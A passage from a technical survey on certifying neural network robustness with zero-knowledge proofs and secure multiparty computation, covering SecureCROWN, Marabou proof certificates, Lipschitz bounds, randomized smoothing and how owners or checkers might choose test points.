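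If the network has to run in floating point, the verifier can add a margin for the hardware's rounding. When hardware adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most (n − 1)/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,024 numbers, this bound is about 0.006% of that sum, which is small for an ordinary network. For the neuron that adds and subtracts 100,000,000, the bound is about 24. The verifier would have to allow for any value between about −23 and 25, so it would probably refuse to certify the network. The parties also have to agree on a minimum precision, and the margins add up over many layers. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness.

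A third possibility is to use floating-point numbers inside the proof. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs of ordinary runs using IEEE-754, the standard floating-point format, and attributes the loss of precision in existing proof systems to fixed-point numbers. Proving an ordinary run of CROWN in this format would show that the floating-point version accepted the network, but that version makes rounding errors of its own. To be sound, it would still have to round its bounds outwards and allow for the deployed network's errors on every input in the box.

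## SecureCROWN: joint computation instead of a proof

FairProof and PANDA both require the owner to know the test input, so they can't be used when the input must be kept secret from the owner. The input might be a patient's record, for example, or an inspector might not want the owner to know which inputs will be tested. Ling, Ngo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publicly Auditable Garbled Circuit* that a zero-knowledge proof covers only a single prover's secrets. Parties who each hold secrets can instead use secure multiparty computation to calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

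SecureCROWN, which Song and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies this to the CROWN algorithm. The model owner contributes the weights, and the inspector contributes x0, ε and the two classes to compare. Together they compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the other class. A positive bound means "robust" and anything else means "unknown". Only the inspector receives the bound, so the owner doesn't learn whether the network passed.

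### Calculating with shares

To share a secret number, its holder picks a random number as one share and subtracts it from the secret to get the other. The arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴ in SecureCROWN. For a smaller example, suppose it wraps around at 100, the owner has the weight 7, and the inspector has the input 5. The owner keeps the share 62 and sends 45 to the inspector, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. The inspector splits 5 into 81 for the owner and 24 for itself. Whatever the secret is, a single share is equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

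To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares. The owner gets 43 and the inspector 69, which sum to 12 after wrapping. Multiplication needs help from a dealer, who gives the parties shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c:

| Number | Owner's share | Inspector's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Input | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a | 40 | 63 | 3 |
| b | 15 | 94 | 9 |
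| c = ab | 88 | 39 | 27 |
| Weight × input | 72 | 63 | 35 |

The parties reveal two differences to each other, e = 7 − 3 = 4 and d = 5 − 9 = −4, or 96. Neither party knows a or b, so the differences look random. The product of the two secrets equals c + d·a + e·b + d·e, and each party can compute its share of this sum alone. The same method multiplies whole matrices.

Comparisons use function secret sharing, a technique that Boyle, Chandran and colleagues developed further in *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (2020). Both parties see the sum of the secret number and a random mask that neither knows. Each party applies a key from the dealer to this sum and gets a share of the answer to whether the secret number is negative.

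### Removing choices that depend on secrets

An ordinary program chooses the lines around a ReLU by checking whether the neuron is always on, always off, or neither. Parties working on shares can't take different branches for different neurons, because the choice would reveal which case applies. SecureCROWN computes the slope for a neuron whose input lies between l and r with one formula:

α = ReLU(r) / (ReLU(r) + ReLU(−l) + s), where s = 0.0001.

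The constant s prevents division by zero. Without it, the formula gives the slope of CROWN's upper line in all three cases, such as 0.8125 for z₂ in the earlier example. Every ReLU on shares still contains a comparison, but all the neurons in a layer now go through the same steps, so the parties can process them in one batch.

SecureCROWN uses this slope for both lines, as Fast-Lin does. The upper and lower bounds can then share one matrix A, which saves computation, but the radii SecureCROWN proves are usually smaller than those from CROWN's own rule. Song and colleagues compare SecureCROWN with an unencrypted verifier that also uses the same slope for both lines, so their tests don't measure this reduction.

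The slope also requires a division, which is imprecise on shares. The parties look up a rough value w for 1/x and refine it with the Newton–Raphson step w(2 − xw). For x = 1.6, where 1/x is 0.625, a first guess of 0.6 becomes 0.624 after one step and 0.6249984 after two. Each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. SecureCROWN stores 26 fractional bits and starts with about 13 correct bits, so one step is enough.

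### A false "robust" from the small constant

The constant s makes every slope slightly too small, so the upper line can dip below the ReLU. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change an outcome when the bound is close to zero, and leave a provably sound version to future work. In their tests on one network, increasing s to 0.1 changed no outcomes.

A dishonest owner could make the error much larger. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and one hidden neuron, which receives 0.0009x. Let the predicted class's lead be 0.85 minus 1,000 times the neuron's output, or 0.85 − 0.9x. At x = 1 the lead is −0.05, so the network isn't robust. The neuron is never off, so its slope should be 1, but the formula gives 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0001) = 0.9. The computed lower bound on the lead is therefore 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, and the inspector concludes "robust" even though both parties followed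 the protocol exactly.

Raising every upper line by s and lowering every lower line by s would fix this. In the example it would reduce the bound by 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, to −0.06, and the result would be "unknown".

### Measurements

Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They ran both parties on one machine with four processor threads and simulated the network connection. The simulated local network had a bandwidth of 10 Gbps and a round-trip time of 0.05 ms. The wide-area networks had bandwidths of 370 or 600 Mbps and round-trip times of 40 or 60 ms. The table gives results for six of the ReLU networks, each at a radius where some queries succeeded and others didn't.

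| Dataset | Layers × neurons | ε | Robust / unknown | Sent online (MB) | Prepared offline (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 20 | 0.045 | 43 / 56 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| MNIST | 3 × 256 | 0.015 | 49 / 51 | 32 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 5 × 256 | 0.015 | 50 / 50 | 113 | 5.7 |
| MNIST | 7 × 256 | 0.015 | 30 / 69 | 239 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 100 | 0.002 | 24 / 21 | 86 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 × 200 | 0.001 | 28 / 24 | 604 | 31.1 |

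SecureCROWN and the unencrypted verifier reached the same conclusion on every query. The average difference between their bounds was usually well under 1%. The largest was 9.2%, on the seven-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where both returned "unknown" for every query.

The stated range of 0.1 to 200 seconds covers only the online phase. It excludes the dealer's preparation, which took another 71 seconds for the largest network. In the online phase, the three smallest networks took at most 9.9 seconds and the largest took 151 to 200.5. Sending 604 MB over the local connection takes about half a second, so most of that time is computation.

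The parties can't reuse the dealer's material, because masking two secrets with the same a would reveal the difference between them. If the 31 GB is for one query, as the operation counts suggest, 100 queries would need about 3 TB.

These networks are narrower than PANDA's largest, which has 1,024 neurons per layer. Communication grows with the square of the width, so a network that wide with three to five layers would need very roughly 0.5 to 1.8 GB per query. Song and colleagues estimate that a straightforward extension to ResNet-18, a common convolutional image network, would require sending terabytes. Sigmoid and tanh activations would need new branch-free formulas.

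Loose bounds are a separate limit. The CIFAR-10 radii in the table are smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel, which is about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a radius of 0.0078, or two steps, the five-layer network passed none of its 45 queries.

### Hidden test points and the revealed margin

SecureCROWN's main advantage over PANDA is that it keeps x0 and ε secret from the network's owner. An owner who knew the test points in advance could train the network to be robust only at those points. Requiring the owner to commit to the network before the inspector names the points also prevents this, but only once for each set of points, because the owner must see them to produce a PANDA proof. With SecureCROWN, the inspector can reuse the same points on the next version of the network.

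In return, the inspector learns more about the weights. PANDA shows only that a bound the parties agreed on holds, while SecureCROWN gives the inspector the computed bound itself. When ε is close to zero, that bound is almost exactly the difference between two class scores at x0. In the earlier network with two inputs, the first class leads by 1 at (1, 0.5), by 1 at (1.1, 0.5) and by 1.2 at (1, 0.6). From these three queries, the inspector can work out that the lead near this point is 2x₂, which is the difference between the two rows of secret weights. The owner can't see x0 or ε, so it can't tell such a query from a genuine test.

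The parties could instead reveal only whether the bound is positive. This would take one more comparison, which requires two rounds of messages and 65 bits in SecureCROWN. An inspector could still search for the largest radius that passes, and 20 yes-or-no answers would narrow the range by a factor of about a million, so the owner would also need to limit the number of queries.

### What a cheating party could do

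SecureCROWN treats the network's architecture as public. Its privacy guarantee assumes that both parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. It also assumes that the dealer doesn't collude with either party, because a party who knew the masks could recover the hidden values. In the multiplication example, an inspector who learned that a = 3 could add it to the revealed difference, 4, to recover the weight, 7.

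An owner who doesn't follow the protocol can change the answer without the protocol detecting it. At the end, the owner sends its share of the bound to the inspector. Suppose the bound is −3, which is 97 when numbers wrap at 100, and the owner's and inspector's shares are 41 and 56. If the owner sends 51 instead of 41, the inspector adds 51 and 56 to get 107, which wraps to 7, and concludes "robust".

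The owner can also enter the weights of a different, more robust network. SecureCROWN has no commitment, so the inspector can't connect the result to the network the owner actually uses.

Outsiders also can't check the result later, as Zhong and colleagues note in comparing SecureCROWN with PANDA, whose proofs anyone can check at any time. SecureCROWN's security proof shows that a program that knows only the inspector's inputs and the result can produce messages that nobody can tell apart from those of a real run. An inspector could therefore invent a convincing record for any result. Signatures on the owner's messages would prevent that, but an outsider still couldn't tell whether the owner had computed the messages honestly.

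### Adding commitments and protection against cheating

Song and colleagues suggest protecting the shares with authentication tags. Each shared number comes with a shared tag, equal to the number times a secret key that neither party knows. An owner who adds 10 to its share would also have to add 10 times the key to its share of the tag, but could only guess that amount.

SecureCROWN estimates the extra work needed to protect against cheating by running the same algorithm on the five-layer MNIST network in MP-SPDZ, a general secure computation toolkit. Protection increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 TB. SecureCROWN's specialised but unprotected version took 4.3 seconds and 113 MB, so a specialised protected version could be far faster than the toolkit.

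Much of what it needs already exists. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) protects ordinary runs of a network against cheating, using function secret sharing for ReLUs and rounding. The paper reports that LightShark is 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as Shark, the earlier system from which SecureCROWN takes its rounding and reciprocal methods.

Even with protection against cheating, the owner could enter a different network, because the protocol would process whatever weights it received. To prevent this, the parties must also check the shares against a published commitment. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework for audits of private machine learning that includes such a check. The paper reports that the check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives tested. Nobody appears to have published a system for joint bound propagation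 that combines such a check with protection against cheating.

A weaker option is to make cheating risky. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin) studies protocols that catch cheating with a fixed probability and give the honest party evidence that outsiders can check. This might deter an owner with a reputation to lose, but the evidence shows only that someone cheated, so an outsider still couldn't confirm that a result was honest.

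Other protocols let anyone confirm the output from a public transcript, even if every participant cheated, but they require about twice the online work. In a robustness test, the inspector would have to commit to x0 and ε as well. Outsiders would then know only that the network passed at some hidden point, and the inspector could not reveal that point to them without also revealing it to the owner.

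## Proofs exported by complete verifiers

At ε = 0.45, the two-input network from the PANDA example is robust, but CROWN can't prove it. A complete verifier can, by splitting the problem into cases. In a larger network that search may take hours, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to repeat it. The proof only has to cover the check of the result, so its size depends on how much computation that check takes. Similarly, PANDA leaves the search for lines around a sigmoid out of the proof.

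Some complete verifiers already export proofs that a separate program can check. They do this because verifiers are complicated, and bugs have led some of them to declare false claims proven. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, engineers then only have to verify the simple checking program instead of the whole verifier. The checking program needs the network's weights, but the owner could run the same checks inside a zero-knowledge proof.

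### Splitting on neuron states

A complete verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for a contradiction. If linear bounds don't give one, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input z could have either sign and creates an "on" branch, where z ≥ 0 and the ReLU outputs z, and an "off" branch, where z ≤ 0 and it outputs 0. The verifier repeats this within each branch until it finds a real counterexample or has refuted every branch.

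The branches form a tree whose leaves are the refuted cases. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits. Many leaves fix only a few neurons, because a contradiction often appears before the verifier fixes the rest. In a network with four ReLUs, for example, a leaf that fixes one of them covers 8 of the 16 activation patterns.

The two-input network needs only one split. At ε = 0.45, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 1.45, and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.95. The first neuron's input, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, is always positive, but z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.4 to 1.4. A counterexample would make the margin g = ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁) positive. The verifier can rule out even g ≥ 0 by splitting on z₂:

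- **On:** g = z₂ − z₁ = −2x₂, so a counterexample needs 2x₂ ≤ 0.
- **Off:** g = −z₁, so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

### A Farkas certificate

Both cases are impossible because x₁ and x₂ are positive. In general, Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradictory set of linear inequalities has a short refutation made of non-negative multipliers that combine the inequalities into 0 ≤ −1.

In the "on" branch, the inequalities are 2x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ −0.05. Multiplying them by 10 and 20 and adding gives

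20x₂ − 20x₂ ≤ 0 − 1, or 0 ≤ −1.

In the "off" branch, adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ −0.55 and −x₂ ≤ −0.05 gives 0 ≤ −0.6. Any negative number on the right is a contradiction, so the owner can keep whole-number multipliers instead of scaling them to 5/3 to get 0 ≤ −1.

Finding the multipliers takes linear programming, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and sign tests. Without the sign tests, one could multiply the true inequalities x₂ ≤ 0.95 and x₂ ≤ 1.95 by 1 and −1, add the results, and appear to derive 0 ≤ −1.

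The proof must also show that every split has both branches. At ε = 0.6 the network isn't robust, but its "off" branch is still contradictory, because x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.3. If the owner could leave out the "on" branch, they could prove a false claim.

### Marabou's proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, a complete verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou describes the network by equations and gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. A refutation is a vector with one multiplier for each equation. The multipliers can have either sign, because an equation, unlike an inequality, still holds in the same form when multiplied by a negative number. The checking program adds up the multiplied equations, then computes the largest value the left-hand side of the sum can take within the bounds. If this value is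 negative, the left-hand side can't equal zero as the equation requires, so the branch is impossible.

In the "on" branch above, the equation is g + 2x₂ = 0, with g ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.05. A multiplier of −1 gives −g − 2x₂ = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −0.1.

This form would work well in a zero-knowledge proof because rounding the multipliers can't make a false claim pass. Any multipliers give a true equation, so badly rounded ones can only fail to reach a contradiction. Isac and colleagues also note that the check needs no division, so the owner wouldn't have to rescale numbers as PANDA does. With integer weights and correctly rounded bounds, the proof would hold exactly for the committed weights in exact arithmetic, but it wouldn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

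The bounds on the network's internal variables need proofs too. Marabou records many of these bounds as lemmas. For example, if it has shown that ReLU(z) ≤ 5, it can conclude that z ≤ 5. The lemma contains a vector that proves the bound on ReLU(z) and the name of the rule used to derive the bound on z. Marabou also tightens some bounds before it starts recording, and the 2022 proofs don't cover this step. A zero-knowledge version would have to cover it, because a checker without the weights couldn't recompute those bounds.

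Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou found that 113 of the 180 queries had no counterexample, and its proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Proof checking failed at 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors, but a more precise solver confirmed that all 77 were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds on each. A network's owner could find and repair such leaves privately before producing a zero-knowledge proof.

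### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou learns many lemmas that its final contradictions never use. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) traced each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and deleted the rest. They also removed lemmas that a contradiction used but did not need. For instance, if the left-hand side is at most −2 and dropping a lemma would raise this limit by 1, the limit is still negative, so the contradiction still holds.

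The table shows their average results for one version of the method. The number of vectors includes both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 6 hidden layers of 50 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 65 to 198 ReLUs | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
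| CORA (MNIST digits) | 7 layers of 250 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 neurons of three kinds | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 2 hidden layers of 16 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 1 hidden layer of 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

These averages cover only queries that every version of the method solved. Before minimization, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 GB. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures, but 29 queries still exceeded the five-hour limit. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

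The SafeNLP results also help explain why CROWN certified so few of that benchmark's queries in PANDA's tests. Marabou found counterexamples for 599 of the benchmark's 1,080 queries and, with minimization, proved 219 claims. Many of CROWN's failures may therefore be cases where the network wasn't robust, although the two groups didn't necessarily test the same queries.

### Counting the constraints

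Checking one vector uses each of the network's weights once, as running the network on one input does. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, with 13,000 weights and 305 biases. Marabou uses three variables for each ReLU (its input, its output and the difference between them) and one for each network input and output, which makes 910 in total.

After combining the equations, the owner must multiply each variable's coefficient by the variable's upper bound if the coefficient is positive and by its lower bound if it is negative. To prove this, the owner can write the coefficient as p − n, multiply the upper bound by p and the lower bound by n, and use range proofs to show that p and n aren't negative. These are the non-negative multipliers from Farkas' lemma. A dishonest owner would gain nothing by making both too large, because that would only raise the limit on the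 left-hand side.

Each vector therefore takes about 15,100 multiplications and 1,821 range proofs, including one for the final sign. The same calculation for CORA gives about 587,000 multiplications and 12,089 range proofs per vector.

| Proof | Vectors | Multiplications (millions) | Range proofs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 100 leaves and no lemmas | 100 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| ACAS Xu, average after minimization | 52,890 | 800 | 96 |
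| CORA, average after minimization | 8,820 | 5,180 | 107 |

Most of the multiplications are easy to prove. Marabou expresses a split by changing the variables' bounds, so the equations stay the same at every leaf. The owner can therefore stack all the vectors into one matrix and prove a single matrix product with the protocol PANDA uses.

The range proofs would take longer. For PANDA's largest ReLU network, the proof has about 45 million lookups and took 226 seconds to produce. If each range proof needs three lookups because the numbers are too large for one table, the average ACAS Xu proof would have about 290 million lookups. At PANDA's speed, that would take roughly 25 minutes on one processor core. This estimate leaves out masking and the constraints showing that each vector uses the correct bounds for its branch, but it suggests that proofs for networks of this size are feasible.

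### Compact proofs that are hard to check

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes a proof format that records only the neuron states at each leaf, without any multipliers. This makes the format compact, though a smaller certificate doesn't necessarily make a smaller zero-knowledge proof. The simple format also lets several verifiers use it, and Duong et al. added it to Marabou, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with splitting.

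The program that checks these proofs has to refute every leaf again. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, it does this by passing each leaf to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. Running such a solver inside a zero-knowledge proof would be very slow. The owner could instead run the solver privately and store Farkas multipliers for each leaf, splitting any leaf that linear inequalities alone don't refute.

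The trees can be small. Duong and colleagues tested 400 problems on 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves and αβ-CROWN's averaged 230. The checking program confirmed 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% from the other. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checking program.

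Trees of this size might add little to a PANDA proof. In the two-input example, running CROWN separately in the two branches gives upper limits of −0.1 and −0.6 on the margin, which proves the claim. In a larger network, the owner could prove the bounds on the hidden layers once and reuse them in every branch, because a branch only removes possible inputs. Each leaf would then need only the final backward pass. That pass takes about 3 million multiplications for PANDA's largest network, so 230 leaves would add about 700 million to the 5.4 billion that CROWN already needs.

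However, the reused bounds may be too loose to refute some leaves, and the tree would then have to grow. The owner would also need a way to use each branch's condition, such as z ≥ 0, in the bound. αβ-CROWN does this with non-negative multipliers, much like those in a Farkas certificate, and each multiplier would need a range proof.

### Proofs about a simplified network

Another way to reduce the work is to verify a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves that the smaller network satisfies the claim, and the other proves that the claim then also holds for the original.

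They shrink the network by removing neurons and replacing their combined effect with an interval. Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and another's between 0.2 and 0.35, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.05 and 0.4, so the smaller network can add an unknown number from this interval instead. Checking the replacement takes only interval arithmetic.

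In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner would commit to both networks and keep both secret. Halving the width of every hidden layer removes about three quarters of the weights between those layers, which makes each vector shorter. But the intervals loosen the bounds, so the tree may need more leaves. Elboher and colleagues left the implementation and evaluation to future work, so no measurements show which effect is larger.

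### Zero-knowledge proofs of logical refutations

*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives a related protocol for proving that a logical formula can't be satisfied. The prover finds a refutation in private, then proves that each of its steps is valid. For example, one step might combine "a or b" with "not a or c" to conclude "b or c". The refutation is complete when it reaches an empty clause, which can't be true.

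To use this protocol with a neural network, the owner would have to translate every multiplication and addition into logical operations on individual bits, whereas a Farkas certificate uses arithmetic that proof systems already handle well.

zkPi, from 2024, proves in zero knowledge that someone has a proof of a theorem in Lean, the proof assistant that TorchLean uses. The theorem itself is public. A theorem about a particular network would normally contain its weights, so the owner would have to restate it as a claim about weights that match a commitment, and then prove inside Lean that the commitment was computed correctly. It would probably be easier to divide the work. The general theorem that CROWN's bounds are valid doesn't mention any secret weights, so anyone can check it openly in Lean. Only the calculation on a particular network needs a zero-knowledge proof.

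Zhong and colleagues knew of only one zero-knowledge system before PANDA that could certify local robustness, FairProof. FairProof, PANDA and Azkaban can't prove that a tree exported by a complete verifier is valid.

### What the size of the tree reveals

Showing the checker the tree would reveal which neurons can switch on or off within the box. Even the number of leaves depends on the secret weights. In the two-input network, linear bounds are enough up to a radius of about 0.417, so the proof has one leaf below that radius and two above it. A checker who asked for proofs at several radii could find the point where the number changes. This would reveal the result of a calculation on the weights, as would publishing the largest radius that CROWN can prove.

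The owner can hide the exact number of vectors by padding the tree. Any leaf can be split again on another neuron, and the same vector refutes both new leaves, because the extra condition only tightens the bounds. Padding to the next power of two at most doubles the number of vectors, though the checker would still learn the approximate size. The average ACAS Xu proof would grow from 52,890 vectors to 65,536, an increase of 24%.

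Hiding the size completely would require the same number of vectors for every query. With 524,288 vectors, the average ACAS Xu proof would be about ten times as large as necessary. Some queries might need even more, and the checker would learn something about the weights whenever the owner failed to produce a proof.

### Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

A Lipschitz bound is one of two other kinds of certificate that take little computation to check. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. In the two-input network, changing both inputs by up to ε changes z₁ and z₂ by at most 2ε each. ReLU never makes a change larger, so the margin changes by at most 4ε. The margin is −1 at the original input, so the network is robust up to a radius of 0.25, the same radius that interval bounds can prove.

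To prove this limit, the owner only needs to add up the absolute values of the weights in each row, take the largest sum in each layer, and multiply those sums together. The limit holds for every input, so the owner can prove it once and then prove one ordinary run of the network for each new x0. But multiplying the sums over many layers often gives a limit that is too loose to use.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a class has probability p > 1/2, that class remains the most likely within a straight-line distance of

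s·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If 1,000 noisy copies all give a class chosen in advance, one can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997. With s = 0.25, the radius is then about 0.69. For an MNIST image, this guarantees that every pixel can change by about 0.025 at once.

The owner could prove these runs the same way as the random samples described in connection with FairProof. Unlike a result from those samples, this one covers every input within the radius, because a small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of the noisy copies. But it applies to the smoothed classifier, so the owner would have to use that classifier and run the network many times for each prediction.

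| Certificate | What it proves | What the proof must check | Zero-knowledge system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | An output bound on the whole box | Matrix products, signs, and the lines around each activation | PANDA |
| Zonotope | An output bound on the whole box | Matrix products, absolute values, and the band around each activation | Azkaban |
| Branch tree | An output bound on the whole box, including many that looser methods can't prove | A contradiction at every leaf, all lemmas, and both branches of every split | None known to Zhong and colleagues |
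| Lipschitz bound | A limit on how fast the output changes, for all inputs | Sums of absolute weights, and one ordinary run for each x0 | None known to Zhong and colleagues |
| Randomized smoothing | Robustness of the smoothed classifier, with a stated confidence | The random noise and many ordinary runs | None known to Zhong and colleagues |

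## What an accepted proof leaves open about the model

If the cryptography is secure, the rounding is sound, and the checker accepts a proof that a committed network satisfies an output bound on a box of inputs, then the bound holds for those weights on that box. The proof doesn't establish whether the network's answers are right or whether anyone uses this network.

### A network that ignores its input

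If the last layer of the two-input network from the PANDA example had all-zero weights and a bias of (1, 0), the class scores would be 1 and 0 for every input, so the network would always predict the first class. CROWN would start with A = (0, 0) and d = −1, and none of its later steps would change either. It would therefore prove that the margin is at most −1 around any x0, however large ε is. PANDA could turn this into a valid proof, which would hide the zero weights from the checker.

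*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for randomized smoothing, in which a classifier returns one class with probability 0.75 whatever the input is. With noise of standard deviation s, every input gets a certified radius of about 0.67s.

They also describe a more general problem, which is that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest input with a different class, whether or not the current class is correct, and an attacker may already have altered the input. For example, the original two-input network's scores swap when x₂ changes sign, so it predicts the first class at (1, 0.5) and the second class at (1, −0.5), with a true radius of 0.5 in both cases. If an attacker moves the input from the first point to the second, CROWN can certify the wrong answer as easily as the right one.

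### Proving accuracy on the same commitment

The checker can rule out some useless networks by choosing C so that the correct class for x0 must score higher than every other class. The checker takes the correct class from a reliable source, such as a doctor's diagnosis, rather than from the network's prediction. The network that always predicts the first class then fails wherever another class is correct.

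The limit u must also be below 0. PANDA's standard robustness claim, f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x), allows ties, so a network whose scores are all 0 would satisfy it for every label.

If the claim requires CROWN to certify the correct class, a missing certificate could mean that the network's answer is wrong, that the network is fragile, or that CROWN's bounds are too loose. A separate accuracy proof shows how many answers are wrong. The owner could then claim jointly that the committed network classifies at least a of these n labelled inputs correctly and that CROWN certifies the correct class within ε for at least k of them. The parties should count accuracy separately for each class, because if 95% of patients are low-risk, a network that always answers "low-risk" is 95% accurate.

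Accuracy proofs need only ordinary runs of the network. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a system in which the owner proves the network's output on every input in a test set. Each proof includes the same hash of the weights, which acts as the commitment. Anyone can calculate the accuracy by comparing the outputs with the correct labels. For a small network tested on MNIST, the proofs total less than 100 MB.

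If the owner publishes every output, a competitor could use them to train a copy of the network. The owner can avoid this with one further proof that checks the individual proofs, counts the correct answers and reveals only the total. But a single total can hide differences between groups. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition that works much better on white and male faces.

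Other systems prove different measurements:

- *zkLLMPoT* includes a proof that a committed language model reaches a claimed score on public test sequences.
- *Confidential Guardian* (2025) tests calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The protocol groups a committed model's predictions by confidence and alerts the auditor if the error in any group exceeds a public threshold.
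- *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* lets a user choose any function of the weights and training data, which the owner then computes and proves. The owner also proves that the weights came from training on a committed dataset. The paper puts the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

In principle, the function in the last system could run both CROWN and an accuracy test, which would tie the robustness and accuracy claims to the same commitment.

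A high score on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how the network performs on new data if the owner saw the test set before committing to the network. Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to an owner who exploits this. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the manipulation.

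To keep the test data independent of both the network and its training data, the owner commits to the network first, and the auditor then draws fresh inputs. If the network classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that its accuracy on the population they were drawn from is at least about 93.7%. The auditor can't safely reuse the inputs if the owner has learned a substantial part of them.

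### One box per certificate

A robustness certificate covers one box around one input. For an MNIST image with ε = 0.015, the box is at most 0.03 wide in each of 784 dimensions, so it fills at most about one part in 10¹¹⁹⁴ of the space of possible images. A thousand certificates cover at most about one part in 10¹¹⁹¹.

These figures overstate the problem, because most possible images look like static, which nobody needs the network to classify. But a new handwritten digit will almost certainly differ from every earlier one by more than 0.015 in at least one pixel, so the earlier certificates don't cover it.

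One solution is to certify each input as it arrives. FairProof does this by giving each customer a certificate for their own application, and Luck and colleagues list it among the systems that resist their attack. Certifying each input with PANDA would take between 20 seconds and about six minutes on the networks tested. That delay might be acceptable for a loan application, but not for a car that has to brake. The certificate would also cover only the input that reached the network, which an attacker might already have changed.

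The alternative is to certify a sample and generalise from it. If the parties draw the inputs at random after the commitment, the earlier limit for random samples applies, so after 1,000 certificates without a failure, the failure rate in the same population is probably below about 0.3%. This limit applies to inputs that arise in the same way as the sample, not to those chosen by an attacker, who will look for one that fails.

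Certificates can rule out a trigger that changes the class inside the certified boxes around the tested inputs, but not hidden behaviour outside them. Testing may not reveal that behaviour either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

### Who chooses the test points

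An owner who chooses the points can present only the successes, a risk that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. This would be easy on their text-detection network, even though CROWN certified only 3 of 100 queries. An owner who wanted 1,000 certificates would need to try about 33,000 texts, which would take less than five seconds at about 0.14 milliseconds per query. Producing the 1,000 proofs would take just under six hours on one processor core. Every proof would be valid, but anyone who saw only the successes would get a false impression of the network.

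If the checker chooses the points, it can focus on cases where a mistake would do the most harm. PANDA requires it to name new points after each commitment, whereas SecureCROWN can keep them hidden. But points chosen this way don't represent ordinary use, so the success rate on them may be higher or lower than on typical inputs.

Selecting test inputs at random prevents either party from favouring convenient points. The parties first agree on a population of inputs, such as a large archive of medical questions, on the form of the claim, and on ε, because an owner free to choose ε could shrink it until almost every input passed. The owner then commits to the network, and public randomness selects the inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* uses public randomness to fix the order of training data, and the same source could select test points.

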